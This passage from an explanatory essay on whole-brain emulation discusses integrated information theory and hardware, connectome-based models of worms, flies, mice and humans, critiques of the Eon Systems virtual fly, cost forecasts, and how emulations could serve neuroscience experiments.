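Marshall and colleagues found that analyzing the computer at a coarser scale, with each register treated as one large unit, didn't change the result. IIT allows large units if they are themselves integrated, but the computer's natural units don't line up with the parts of the simulation, and the bottlenecks remain. Marshall and colleagues add that a bigger computer of this design could simulate any system and would still break up.

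These calculations show what IIT implies, not that it is true. A functionalist could accept the results and still say that the computer has the target's organisation, because changing the bit for P has the effect that changing P would have. Kanai and Ma propose this sort of test.

### An emulated woman on two kinds of hardware

If the same holds for a whole brain, a conventional computer could perfectly emulate a woman complaining of toothache without anyone being in pain. The computer's small complexes would each have a trace of experience, but that experience would be unrelated to the toothache. A supporter of the theory told Communications of the ACM that it made no difference whether such a machine was forecasting the weather, playing poker or simulating a brain.

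IIT has a different consequence for Ana, whose surgeons replaced her neurons with chips. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain whose causal structure closely resembled a natural brain's would be conscious as we are. If Ana's chips act on one another as her neurons did, she may well go on seeing a red bus. But Chalmers also imagined devices in the head that rely on a central computer, by radio, to do their processing. Under IIT, as more of Ana's brain came to depend on that computer, her experience would shrink or break up, though she would still report seeing bright red.

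Chalmers thought it implausible that experience would vanish suddenly, partly because he knew of no fundamental law with such a jump. IIT would be such a law, because a small change in wiring can give the highest φₛ to a different set of units. In one six-unit network, a slight change leaves only four units in the main complex. The cut-off would therefore not be arbitrary, but Ana would still be badly wrong about her own experience.

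Neuromorphic hardware might avoid this. Its physical circuits act as neurons, working in parallel and sending one another brief signals. Cerullo (2015) reports in *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of the theory, that Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch have claimed that a neuromorphic device with brain-like connections and dynamics would be conscious. In 2025 Marshall and colleagues proposed to test a model neuromorphic computer by having it simulate a small target. They thought the computer might have hardly any integrated structure, a rich structure unrelated to the target's, or a rich structure that matched the target's. Only a match would suggest that an emulation on such hardware could share its original's experience.

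The calculation will be difficult because there are about 8 × 10³⁴ ways to divide even 117 units into two groups. The team could take shortcuts with the conventional computer because of its bottlenecks, but a neuromorphic machine has no such bottlenecks. Calling a chip neuromorphic also isn't enough, because its physical connections wouldn't resemble the brain's if one circuit simulated a thousand neurons in turn.

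Someone could reject phi and still think that hardware matters. Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory links consciousness to signals that loop back through the brain instead of only moving forward. Chandaria and colleagues point out that these could be loops in the algorithm or loops of physical cause and effect. An ordinary computer can reproduce the algorithmic loops but might lack the physical ones.

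### Could an experiment support the theory?

The neuroscientist Adrien Doerig and colleagues have argued that experiments couldn't confirm integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's causal structure. Their "unfolding argument" is about feed-forward networks, in which signals never loop back. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that these networks have a Φ, the theory's measure of consciousness, of zero but can reproduce any input-output behaviour. An engineer can unfold a network that has loops by building a fresh copy of its units for every step. For example, unfolding ten steps of a network of two units that copy each other would take eleven pairs, including the starting pair. A brain of 10¹¹ neurons, updated every millisecond, would need about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ units to run for an hour, so the argument is about what is possible in principle.

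If a volunteer presses a button whenever she sees a face, her unfolded counterpart would press it at the same moments. According to IIT, she is conscious and her counterpart isn't, but experimenters rely on reports like these to find out what anyone experiences. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories of this kind are either false or untestable. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) similarly says that the process IIT identifies with consciousness needn't go with any particular behaviour, so IIT's predictions can't be tested directly.

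IIT's supporters agree that systems can behave the same way but differ in experience. In response, they propose testing the theory on healthy adults, who we know are conscious, before applying it to machines. Doerig, Michael Herzog and Aaron Schurger have replied that appealing to first-person experience can't rescue the theory.

The unfolding argument seems too strong, because it would also count against other views on which a system's inner workings matter. Block's machine that looks up its answers behaves just like an intelligent speaker, yet few people conclude that its inner workings are irrelevant. But the argument does expose a weakness in extending IIT from people to computers. Anaesthetic makes a patient's brain less integrated and also stops much of its usual processing, so it is hard to tell from experiments on people which change matters. An emulation on a conventional computer,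 the case we most want to know about, would keep the processing without the integration.

### Conscious grids

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that IIT implies some very simple systems are highly conscious. His example is a circuit that decodes a Reed–Solomon code, a standard way to recover damaged data. According to IIT, a large enough circuit of this kind would be far more conscious than a human being.

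Tononi sent Aaronson a 14-page rebuttal, which Aaronson published in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepts that even a plain grid of logic gates could be highly conscious, and asks Aaronson to stare at a blank wall. Nothing is happening on the wall, but seeing it as an expanse involves many relations between places, which a grid's connections might account for. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024) takes a similar approach to the feeling that time flows, using a grid that is part of a larger complex and whose connections run in one direction.

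A six-unit lattice among the examples of Albantakis and colleagues has a Φ of 11,452, while no complex in the 117-unit computer has a Φ above 6. A flawless emulation of a novelist on a computer of that design might therefore contain nothing as conscious as the six-unit lattice.

Strangeness alone is a weak objection, as it was to Block's example of a country that acts as a brain. But we would need very good evidence to conclude that a grid that does nothing interesting is conscious and that something that could describe its feelings in detail is not.

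### What experiments on brains have found

Some evidence supports the theory. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but doesn't seem essential for consciousness. Marshall and colleagues explain this by its modular, mostly one-way circuits, which would be poorly integrated. The theory also inspired a clinical test in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure the complexity of its electrical response. The test distinguishes conscious from unconscious people well, including sleepers and patients under anaesthetic. However, it doesn't measure Φ itself, and supporters of other theories say they can explain its success too.

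A direct test of IIT against a rival theory gave mixed results. According to the rival, global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), the Cogitate Consortium showed images to 256 people for different lengths of time and recorded their brain activity by three methods. Some activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image did, as IIT's supporters had predicted. But they had also predicted sustained synchrony between areas there, which the researchers didn't find. Supporters of the workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity when the image disappeared, and this was mostly missing.

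Another contest, Intrepid, compares IIT with predictive processing. IIT makes the distinctive prediction that silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they could fire, but not if something has disabled them. Maudlin found a similar idea about idle machinery hard to believe. If experimenters confirmed the prediction, it would count against theories on which only neural activity matters. But the experiments are on brains, so we would still have to extrapolate to computers.

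### Electromagnetic fields and quantum states

Some theorists identify consciousness with something else that a program wouldn't reproduce. The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden thinks it is the brain's electromagnetic field, which neurons create as they fire and which combines information from many cells. An emulation could calculate this field, but the computer wouldn't generate it. The computer's chips have their own fields, whose patterns depend on the circuit layout.

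Anastassiou and colleagues, in *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons* (2011), found that weak electric fields could influence when neurons fired in slices of rat brain. This is a reason to include fields in an emulation if they noticeably change what the brain does. It isn't much evidence that the field itself has experiences, since we would expect the same result if fields were just another way for neurons to influence one another. Kanai and Ma accept that a digital simulation might not be conscious if consciousness depended on such fields or on quantum processes.

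Penrose and Hameroff go beyond Penrose's argument about computability and propose that moments of experience occur when quantum states in microtubules collapse in a particular way. An ordinary computer might predict what a person would say after such a collapse, but no such collapse would occur in the computer.

Tegmark's estimates suggest that the quantum states would disappear far too quickly to matter. Supporters point to signs that anaesthetics act on microtubules. In 2024 Michael Wiest's laboratory reported that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. But microtubules also hold cells in shape and carry materials around them, so the delay doesn't require a quantum explanation. If the theory is nevertheless right, a conscious emulation would need hardware in which the necessary collapses occur, as well as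 the right software. Engineers might one day build such hardware.

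## What have the brain models built so far shown?

The disputes about hardware will remain theoretical until someone has an emulation to run. Researchers have so far built only partial models of worm, fly, mouse and human nervous systems. But these models bear on the assumptions behind emulation, especially those about how much of an animal's behaviour follows from its connectome, the map of its neurons and their connections.

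### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its connectome, the first for any animal, after 15 years of work that included tracing neurons by hand on printed microscope images. They combined images from five worms and found roughly 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between neurons. Other teams have since mapped about ten individual worms. Even so, the computer models that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed in 2025 reproduce only a few of the worm's behaviours.

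A wiring diagram doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs. Most neurons in the worm C. elegans seem to send signals that vary smoothly in strength instead of firing spikes, and biologists have measured only a small share of the ion channels that produce these signals. The worm also has more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can affect neurons without a synapse. In 2023 Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't travel as expected from the anatomy, because neurons were also signalling outside their synapses.

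Recordings could fill some of these gaps, but a crawling worm is hard to record. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second and its body twists into shapes no tracking software can follow. The best recordings cover about half the neurons for a few minutes.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, tried to model the worm from its ion channels up to its muscles. The modellers had to estimate many of the channels' properties from other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but it can't yet learn or find food by smell. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, its neurons drive its body without receiving any feedback. A 2024 model, BAAIWorm, includes this feedback and reproduces the real worm's zigzag movements.

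Critics often cite the lack of a convincing digital worm as a reason to doubt that emulation is possible. Its absence is good evidence that a connectome alone isn't enough, but much weaker evidence that brains lack scale separation, because nobody has yet had the data to build a worm model at the finer levels and see whether it works.

### A fly brain made of identical neurons

A fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, but its wiring has turned out to predict more than one might expect. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome of an adult fly's brain into a network of 127,400 simple spiking neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires if its voltage gets high enough. Two equations describe it between spikes:

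T dv/dt = g − (v − v₀) and τ dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it has received. T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, g in each of its targets rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse between them if the neuron is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. A neuron fires when v reaches −45 millivolts. By these equations, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

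All the neurons follow the same rule with the same numbers, and none fires until something stimulates it. The team took most of the numbers from earlier work on flies and adjusted only one, the 0.275 millivolts.

The researchers tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 makes part of the proboscis lift. They compared the model's predictions with experiments in which they used light to switch neurons on or off in living flies, or imaged the neurons' activity.

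| Prediction | Result in real flies |
|---|---|
| Stimulating any of 11 types of neuron makes the fly extend its proboscis | True of 10 |
| Stimulating any of 95 other types does not | True of 91 |
| Silencing any of six types weakens the response to water | True of five |
| Silencing any of five other types does not | True of four |
| A little-understood class of taste neurons suppresses feeding, but not when the sugar is strong | True |
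| One group of touch neurons in the antennae strongly activates a grooming neuron, and another group does not | True |

The grooming prediction is impressive because a biologist looking only at the direct connections would probably expect both groups of touch neurons to activate the grooming neuron. The first group has 103 synapses onto it and the second has 78. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's effect, though the team hadn't yet tested this explanation in flies.

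Overall, 91% of the model's 164 predictions were correct, or 84% without the 106 neuron types in the first two rows. Only 14 of those 106 types made real flies extend the proboscis, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been correct for about 87% of them, compared with about 95% for the model.

The model's mistakes are also informative. Stimulating a type of neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, probably by inhibiting neurons that suppress the response. In the model those neurons are already silent, so inhibiting them does nothing. The model also failed to predict the role of another type, Usnea, which seems to work by releasing neuropeptides.

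### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this brain model to a simulated body. Andregg (2026) announced the result for Eon in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* and credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy". Shiu and colleagues reported the same percentage for how often the brain model's predictions about neurons were correct. If Eon's figure comes from that score, it doesn't measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

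Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, is more modest. In the company's video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. The brain model, which exchanges signals with the body every 15 milliseconds, produces only part of this behaviour.

| Behaviour | What the connectome model contributed | What other software contributed |
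|---|---|---|
| Walking | A signal for forward speed | A controller, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs |
| Steering | The activity of two types of neuron involved in turning | A rule set by hand converted this activity into a turn, which the controller carried out |
| Grooming | A path from touch neurons to neurons that command grooming | A controller moved the front legs |
| Feeding | A path from taste neurons to MN9 | The body model turned MN9's firing into feeding |
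| Seeing | Very little, since visual activity hardly affected behaviour | A separate visual model, partly trained on a task, calculated that activity |

Eon compares its method to predicting what a car will do from the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but coordinating six legs is a large part of what a fly's nervous system does, and here a trained controller did it. Eon also used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body.

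In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said that any random network might produce a walking fly if someone connected it to the body in this way. Eon hadn't published enough detail to rule this out. Shiu partly agreed, saying the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed that a simulated animal's realistic walk can prove little about its brain model. They connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body, linking the body's 148 sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random. They then trained an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The simulated body walked very much like a real fly. Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring could not have contained a program for walking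 on six. All the learning took place in the artificial network, and Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's.

This seriously weakens the case for treating Eon's walking as evidence of an upload. It matters less for grooming and feeding, because a random network would be unlikely to carry signals from touch neurons to grooming neurons and from taste neurons to MN9. But Shiu and colleagues had already shown that the brain model could carry these signals without a body.

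### The male fly and the video games

The connectome that Shiu and colleagues used didn't include the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, with about 166,700 neurons. Researchers can now trace a path "from eyes to legs in one go", as Greg Jefferis, one of the project's leaders, told HHMI Janelia, the research campus where much of the work took place.

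Within days, programmers showed the connectome playing the video games Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. In other demonstrations, it played the rhythm game Beat Saber or controlled a robot.

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, that most lack a full loop, in which the senses drive the brain, the brain drives the body, and the body's movements change what the senses receive. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration said it had trained on one song and couldn't play others, so it was barely using what it saw. Some programmers added a flexible, trainable program that reads the connectome's activity and chooses the moves. Such a program can learn a game from almost any network, as with the worm and the fly's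 legs. Others trained the connectome itself. Mineault says the connectome is "beside the point" in both cases.

He traces the difficulty to information missing from the connectome. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes, or the receiving neuron's electrical properties. Modellers have to guess these values, take them from other studies, or adjust them until the model works.

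*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) documents a home-built project in which a webcam supplies images to a model of the male fly, which drives a small walking machine. In a real fly, the first few stages of vision use smoothly varying signals, but the model treats every neuron as a spiking one, and the signal dies out at these stages. Neurons further along fired about 0.9 times a second, whatever was in front of the camera.

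The Doom demonstration tried to compensate by supplying a constant current to early visual neurons, and the Mario one by adding background input and noise to every neuron. The builder of the walking machine instead replaced the first stages of vision with ordinary computer vision software, which detected movement and passed the results to neurons beyond the block. The wiring worked well from there, and an approaching object made the fly's main escape neuron fire 132 times a second. Motion sensors on the machine also sent signals back to the model, so this project did have a loop.

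### Does the real wiring make a difference?

Shiu and colleagues tested what the connectome contributes to their model's feeding response by shuffling the connection strengths. Stimulating the sugar neurons at 100 spikes a second made MN9 fire in every run with the real strengths, but in only 1 run out of 100 with the shuffled ones.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, tried a harder task. Their model of a female fly's brain and nerve cord had 172,433 neurons and kept all of Shiu and colleagues' parameter values. Neither the model nor its connection to the body was trained. Twenty virtual flies, each with different random inputs, searched nine arenas for 32 sources of odour.

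| Version of the fly | Average number of sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 (95%) |
| Shuffled wiring, with each neuron keeping the same number and type of connections | 5.80 (18%) |
| Real wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells | 3.45 (11%) |
| No brain, just a random walk at the same speed | 2.20 (7%) |

The first two rows differ greatly, but the connectome did only part of the navigating. Minnick and colleagues wrote a rule that calculates each turn from the difference in odour between the fly's left and right sides. The connectome only supplied a number for how strongly to approach or avoid the odour. This number was 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with shuffled wiring. In a simpler arena with three sources, the team set the number to 1.44 by hand, and flies with shuffled wiring then reached 2.55 sources on average.

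Some features of behaviour don't need the real wiring. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, simulated the leg circuits of two male flies and compared them with shuffled versions. Many shuffled circuits produced a rhythm at least as regular as the real ones. But walking also requires opposing muscles to alternate, so that a joint bends and then straightens. On a scale where 1 is perfect alternation, the real circuits scored 0.31 and 0.17, while the best shuffled versions scored 0.14 and 0.08. In the real wiring, neurons that excite one set of muscles tend to inhibit the opposing set, a pattern missing from every shuffled circuit. A rhythm is therefore poor evidence that a model has captured how a fly walks, and coordination is better.

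Such comparisons can also be unfair, because modellers often adjust the unknown properties of neurons until the real wiring works, then give the shuffled wiring the same settings (Liu, 2026, *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*). Shiu and colleagues' test is open to this objection, because they chose the strength of a synapse so that sugar would activate MN9. They also found that changing this strength by 30% made little difference, which partly answers the objection. It would have been fairer to tune the shuffled networks too.

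Liu compared real and shuffled wiring in three ways: with settings chosen for the real wiring, with the best settings for each, and with the best settings for each that were consistent with measurements from real flies. The fly's separate dopamine signals for reward and punishment helped its model learn in all three comparisons. On a scale of how accurately the model remembered odours, the real wiring leading out of the mushroom body's main cells scored 0.09 higher than one type of shuffled wiring in the first two comparisons, but 0.09 lower in the third. Liu doesn't conclude that a fly would be better off with random wiring. With the mix of active cells that brain imaging suggests, the model with the real wiring couldn't learn at all, so the model must be wrong in some way.

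Shuffling can also introduce a shortcut. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) reports simulations in which two standard methods of shuffling sent over 10% of the output from smell neurons straight to neurons that command movement, compared with 0.012% in the real connectome. When Park gave the real connectome this shortcut, simulated flies became better at finding food. A shuffled network could therefore do well at a simple task because the task needs only a direct link from smell to movement.

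Together, these studies suggest that a fly's wiring predicts a good deal about which neurons affect which, and something about how its muscles coordinate. They don't yet show that wiring alone can produce any complex behaviour from start to finish without a trained controller or a hand-written rule.

### Learning, chemistry and internal state

A hungry fly and a well-fed one may respond very differently to the same drop of sugar. Shiu and colleagues' model doesn't simulate hunger, so it always responds in much the same way. Eon's fly also mostly lacks arousal, hormones and the effects of recent experience. A connectome alone probably can't show whether a fly was hungry, so a modeller would have to measure the relevant chemicals or choose plausible values for them.

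Neither model learns. Minnick and colleagues gave their model a learning rule based on real flies, in which certain synapses weaken when the neurons that carry an odour signal are active during punishment. All 20 virtual flies approached the odour before training, and none did afterwards. But the flies also avoided the odour after being punished without it, so they hadn't learned to connect the odour with the punishment.

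The cause was unrealistic activity in the mushroom body. In a real fly, an odour activates about 5 to 10% of the cells that encode smells. In the model, 68% responded, and nearly as many kept firing after the odour was gone. This may be partly because some neurons in the smell pathway excite others through electrical synapses, which the connectome doesn't include, while the model counted all their chemical synapses at full strength. When the team reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength, the simulated flies learned to avoid the odour only if it had come with the punishment.

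They found a similar gap in the escape circuit, where the main escape neuron couldn't activate the jump muscle's motor neuron until they added an electrical connection by hand. Repairs like these are encouraging for emulation because each involves a specific, known piece of biology. But the team could spot the errors because biologists already knew how a fly responds to smells and how it jumps. Nobody knows the normal behaviour of many human brain circuits in such detail, so similar errors there would be harder to find.

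None of the fly models comes close to meeting Sandberg and Bostrom's fourth criterion, the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. For flies, that range includes courtship, fighting, sleep and memory.

### Mouse and human brains

A mouse has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece of its brain that anyone has reconstructed in detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have checked only a small fraction of these neurons for errors. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, describes a 230,000-neuron model of the mouse visual cortex. Schons puts the number at 50,000, perhaps because he counts only the neurons modelled in most detail.

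The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers had fully checked 104 neurons among the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it by the time of the 2025 report.

Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to build detailed models of mammalian brains, and in 2009 he said a model of a human brain was possible within ten years. The project's best-known result, from 2015, was a model of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of young rat cortex. The team had measured only some of the cells and connections, and used rules based on these measurements to generate the rest. The model reproduced several patterns of activity seen in real tissue, but it represented a typical piece of cortex, not one from a particular rat.

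The Human Brain Project, which Markram helped to launch, ran from 2013 to 2023 with hundreds of millions of euros from the European Union and its member states. One of its original aims was to simulate a whole human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow focus and its management, and the project was reorganised around shared tools. It produced detailed brain atlases and a computing platform that researchers still use, but no working model of a human brain. This failure shows how unreliable a confident ten-year forecast can be, but it is little evidence about whether emulation is possible, since the project never had a human connectome to work from.

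Computers can now simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, but not in the same detail. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons, the model simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed, which would take ten hours. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, and MRI can't show individual neurons or synapses. The simulated neurons had about 600 synapses each on average, a fifth to a tenth as many as real neurons.

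This was a useful test of computing power, but most of the model's connections were educated guesses. The model can't hold a conversation or learn a job, so it doesn't come close to meeting any of the criteria for an emulated human mind.

### Data, cost and the gap to a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues identify a shortage of data as the main obstacle. Modellers lack the measurements to set each neuron's properties, and nobody has recorded every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. A shortage of computing power can't explain why there is no good digital worm, since by Schons's estimate a single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple neurons.

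The shortage is far worse for large brains. Researchers can record about a million neurons in a mouse roughly 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements a second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would take about 17 trillion measurements a second. Researchers can spend years imaging dead tissue to map its wiring, but they have to record activity in a living brain, where there is little room for equipment and deep neurons are hard to reach. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect maps of wiring to keep getting further ahead of recordings.

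Recordings alone wouldn't be enough to determine a model's settings, because different settings can produce the same activity. Experimenters also need to stimulate or silence neurons and see what changes. Ideally they would then map the same animal's wiring. One team recorded about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish as it responded to various scenes, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope.

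Zanichelli and colleagues suggest using small animals like this to learn how to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. Modellers could then apply the same methods to mammals, whose neurons they can map but not fully record. The plan is sensible, but it works only if structure and function are related in similar enough ways across species. A rule that works for a fish's neurons might fail for a human's, and the failure would be hard to detect without complete human recordings.

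The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Mouse neurons are larger and more complicated, and checking one for errors costs about $1,000. For a complete connectome to cost a billion dollars, the total price per neuron would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. Google's PATHFINDER software, which checks neurons automatically, cuts the manual work about 80-fold, and swelling brain tissue lets researchers trace neurons with ordinary light microscopes.

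Schons gives rough estimates for complete emulations. The mouse and human estimates assume that researchers have already emulated a smaller brain, such as a fly's.

| Brain | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fly or young fish | In three to eight years | About $100 million |
| Mouse | The 2030s | About $1 billion |
| Human | The late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars |

He calls these estimates optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and a human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. By his own simple extrapolation, the first human connectome alone would cost around $100 billion, so the figure in the table seems to rely on further breakthroughs. The Allen Institute also expects a human emulation to be a few decades away, but this isn't an independent estimate, because one of its researchers helped write the 2025 report.

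Even this schedule wouldn't produce a copy of a particular person. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, since nobody will have enough from one. A human emulation built this way might think and learn as people do, but any childhood memories it had wouldn't belong to any one person.

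## Would a working emulation explain how intelligence works?

A human emulation that thought and learned as people do would be a proof of concept, but its builders might still be unable to explain how it thought. This is a problem for the well-known plan in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to reverse-engineer the human brain and use what they learned to build better minds. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2007) divides the plan into stages in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*. Proulx (2007) summarises the stages: researchers scan brains, build emulations from the scans, study the emulations, and then create AI systems that can improve themselves.

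Drew McDermott (2006) objected in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* that even if we scanned a brain into a computer, we still wouldn't understand human intelligence. Proudfoot and Copeland (2012) quote another remark of his in *AI's New Promise* that helps explain why. However detailed a picture you had of the inside of a brain, McDermott said, "you wouldn't know which details were important".

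A working emulation would partly explain how intelligence works, because it would show that the details its builders included were enough to produce intelligent behaviour. But it wouldn't show which of those details were necessary, or what they did. If an emulation with 200 kinds of ion channel could play chess, it might need all 200 or only five.

In Goertzel's outline, people would study the emulations before designing anything better, which suggests a reply to McDermott. McDermott is right about a scan, and about an emulation that nobody has examined. But to refute the plan, he would also have to show that experiments on the emulation would teach us too little. Goertzel thought a quicker route to human-level AI might be programs that control characters in a virtual world, such as talking parrots in Second Life, and learn language from thousands of human users.

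### Copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom concede McDermott's main point. They say that knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and how it responds to signals is different from knowing why it is organised that way. They think it "entirely possible" that we could learn everything about the brain's parts and their interactions without any insight into how these produce intelligence.

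For example, a mechanic could measure every toothed wheel in the old calculating machine that multiplies 6 by 4 and build a perfect copy without noticing that the machine multiplies by repeated addition. Sandberg and Bostrom also describe the opposite case, a simplified model that shows how intelligence could arise from simple parts but isn't intelligent itself.

One practical test of whether we understand a system is whether we can improve it. Adam Safron (2007), in the mailing-list post *Re: answers I'd like, part 2*, argued that we would fail this test with an emulated brain. Neuroscientists had detailed explanations of basic perception, but nothing comparable for "executive functions" such as planning. He wrote that even with a perfect model of one of our best minds, nobody alive would know how to make it more intelligent by altering its neurons, except by speeding them all up.

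Safron was answering Stathis Papaioannou, who found it hard to imagine anyone emulating a brain without first understanding its higher functions. Papaioannou compared doing so to copying a bird's muscles, heart and nerves before building a toy aircraft powered by a rubber band. Safron replied that a model based on the connections between neurons doesn't require knowing how those neurons produce higher functions.

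Safron is right about what emulation logically requires, but Papaioannou may be closer to what would happen in practice. The builders of a human emulation, like those of the fly models, would probably need to know a good deal about what its circuits should do, if only to find their own mistakes.

### The emulation as a diagnostic instrument

Sandberg and Bostrom call a finished emulation an "ideal test bed" for neuroscience. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short companion to Zanichelli and colleagues' report, similarly argues that no other tool, including AI, would combine so much biological realism with so much control over experiments.

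Much of this control comes from rerunning the same moment. A living volunteer can hear a riddle for the first time only once, and her brain is never in exactly the same state twice. Experimenters could save an emulation's state just before the riddle, along with any random numbers the program was about to use. Each rerun would be identical until the experimenters changed something, so any difference would be due to that change.

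Researchers could also examine any variable in the model. They could store the starting state and recompute whatever they later wanted to see, since saving everything would be impractical. Even one byte for each of 86 billion neurons, a thousand times a second, comes to 86 terabytes a second.

Silencing part of a brain would be much easier in an emulation than in a living person. A stroke destroys an irregular patch of tissue, and the patient begins to adapt before anyone can test her. In an emulation, experimenters could silence one cell, or every cell of one type, for a hundredth of a second and then restore them exactly. Neuroscientists have already done this kind of experiment in a fly model and compared the results with real flies.

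Finally, experimenters could remove biological detail until an ability failed. They might replace each neuron's ion channels with a simpler rule for when the neuron fires, or hold the brain's neuromodulators at their average levels. If an emulated man could still do mental arithmetic but could no longer learn a phone number, the removed detail would probably matter more for learning than for arithmetic. This would begin to answer McDermott's question about which details are important.

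OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* did something similar with an artificial network, cutting it down to the smallest circuit that could still perform a given task.

The results would need careful interpretation, because an emulation might still work after losing either of two details but not after losing both. An ability might also fail because the simpler rule needed different settings, not because the original detail was essential. And an emulation that behaved normally when intact might respond to damage differently from a real brain. Builders could check this by reproducing real patients' injuries in the emulation and seeing whether it developed the same problems.

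### Finding what a piece of reasoning depends on

Suppose researchers want to know how Leo, an emulated man, solves a simple puzzle. They tell him that Maya is older than Ben and Ben is older than Carla, then ask who is youngest.

1. They save Leo's state just before the puzzle and let him answer. He says "Carla", and says it again in every unchanged rerun.
2. They go back to the saved state and swap the names in the second statement, so that Carla is older than Ben. Leo now says "Ben". They look for cells whose activity differs between the two runs after he has heard the statements but before he starts to speak.
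3. They repeat the original puzzle, but copy the activity of one group of these cells from the second run. If Leo now says "Ben", the group probably carries information that he uses to answer.
4. They silence the group at different moments. If this confuses him only after he has heard both statements, the group may help to combine them.
5. They try puzzles about height and weight, written puzzles, and a task in which he only has to repeat the statements. If silencing the group also stops him from repeating them, it may simply help him remember words.

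The second step isn't enough because a brain can contain information that it doesn't use for the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from human vision. Researchers can use activity in many parts of the visual system to tell what category of object a person is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

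The third step resembles activation patching, a method for studying artificial networks. Hu and colleagues note that its results can depend on how researchers alter the input and score the output. They also warn that finding a part that affects behaviour doesn't establish what that part does. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's song at once, but if experimenters destroy the region permanently, the song eventually recovers. The sudden silencing evidently disrupts other circuits that can work without the region. In Leo's case, the researchers could silence a group for a second in one run and for a simulated month in another, starting both from the same state.

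Well-chosen experiments can reveal how parts work together. In mice waiting to make a movement, the activity of neurons in both halves of a motor area predicts the movement. Each half might have maintained this activity independently, served as a backup for the other, or depended on the other. In 2016 Li and colleagues briefly silenced one half and found that its activity quickly returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both halves, the activity didn't recover before the mouse had to move. Hu and colleagues conclude that either half can maintain the movement plan and restore it in the other.

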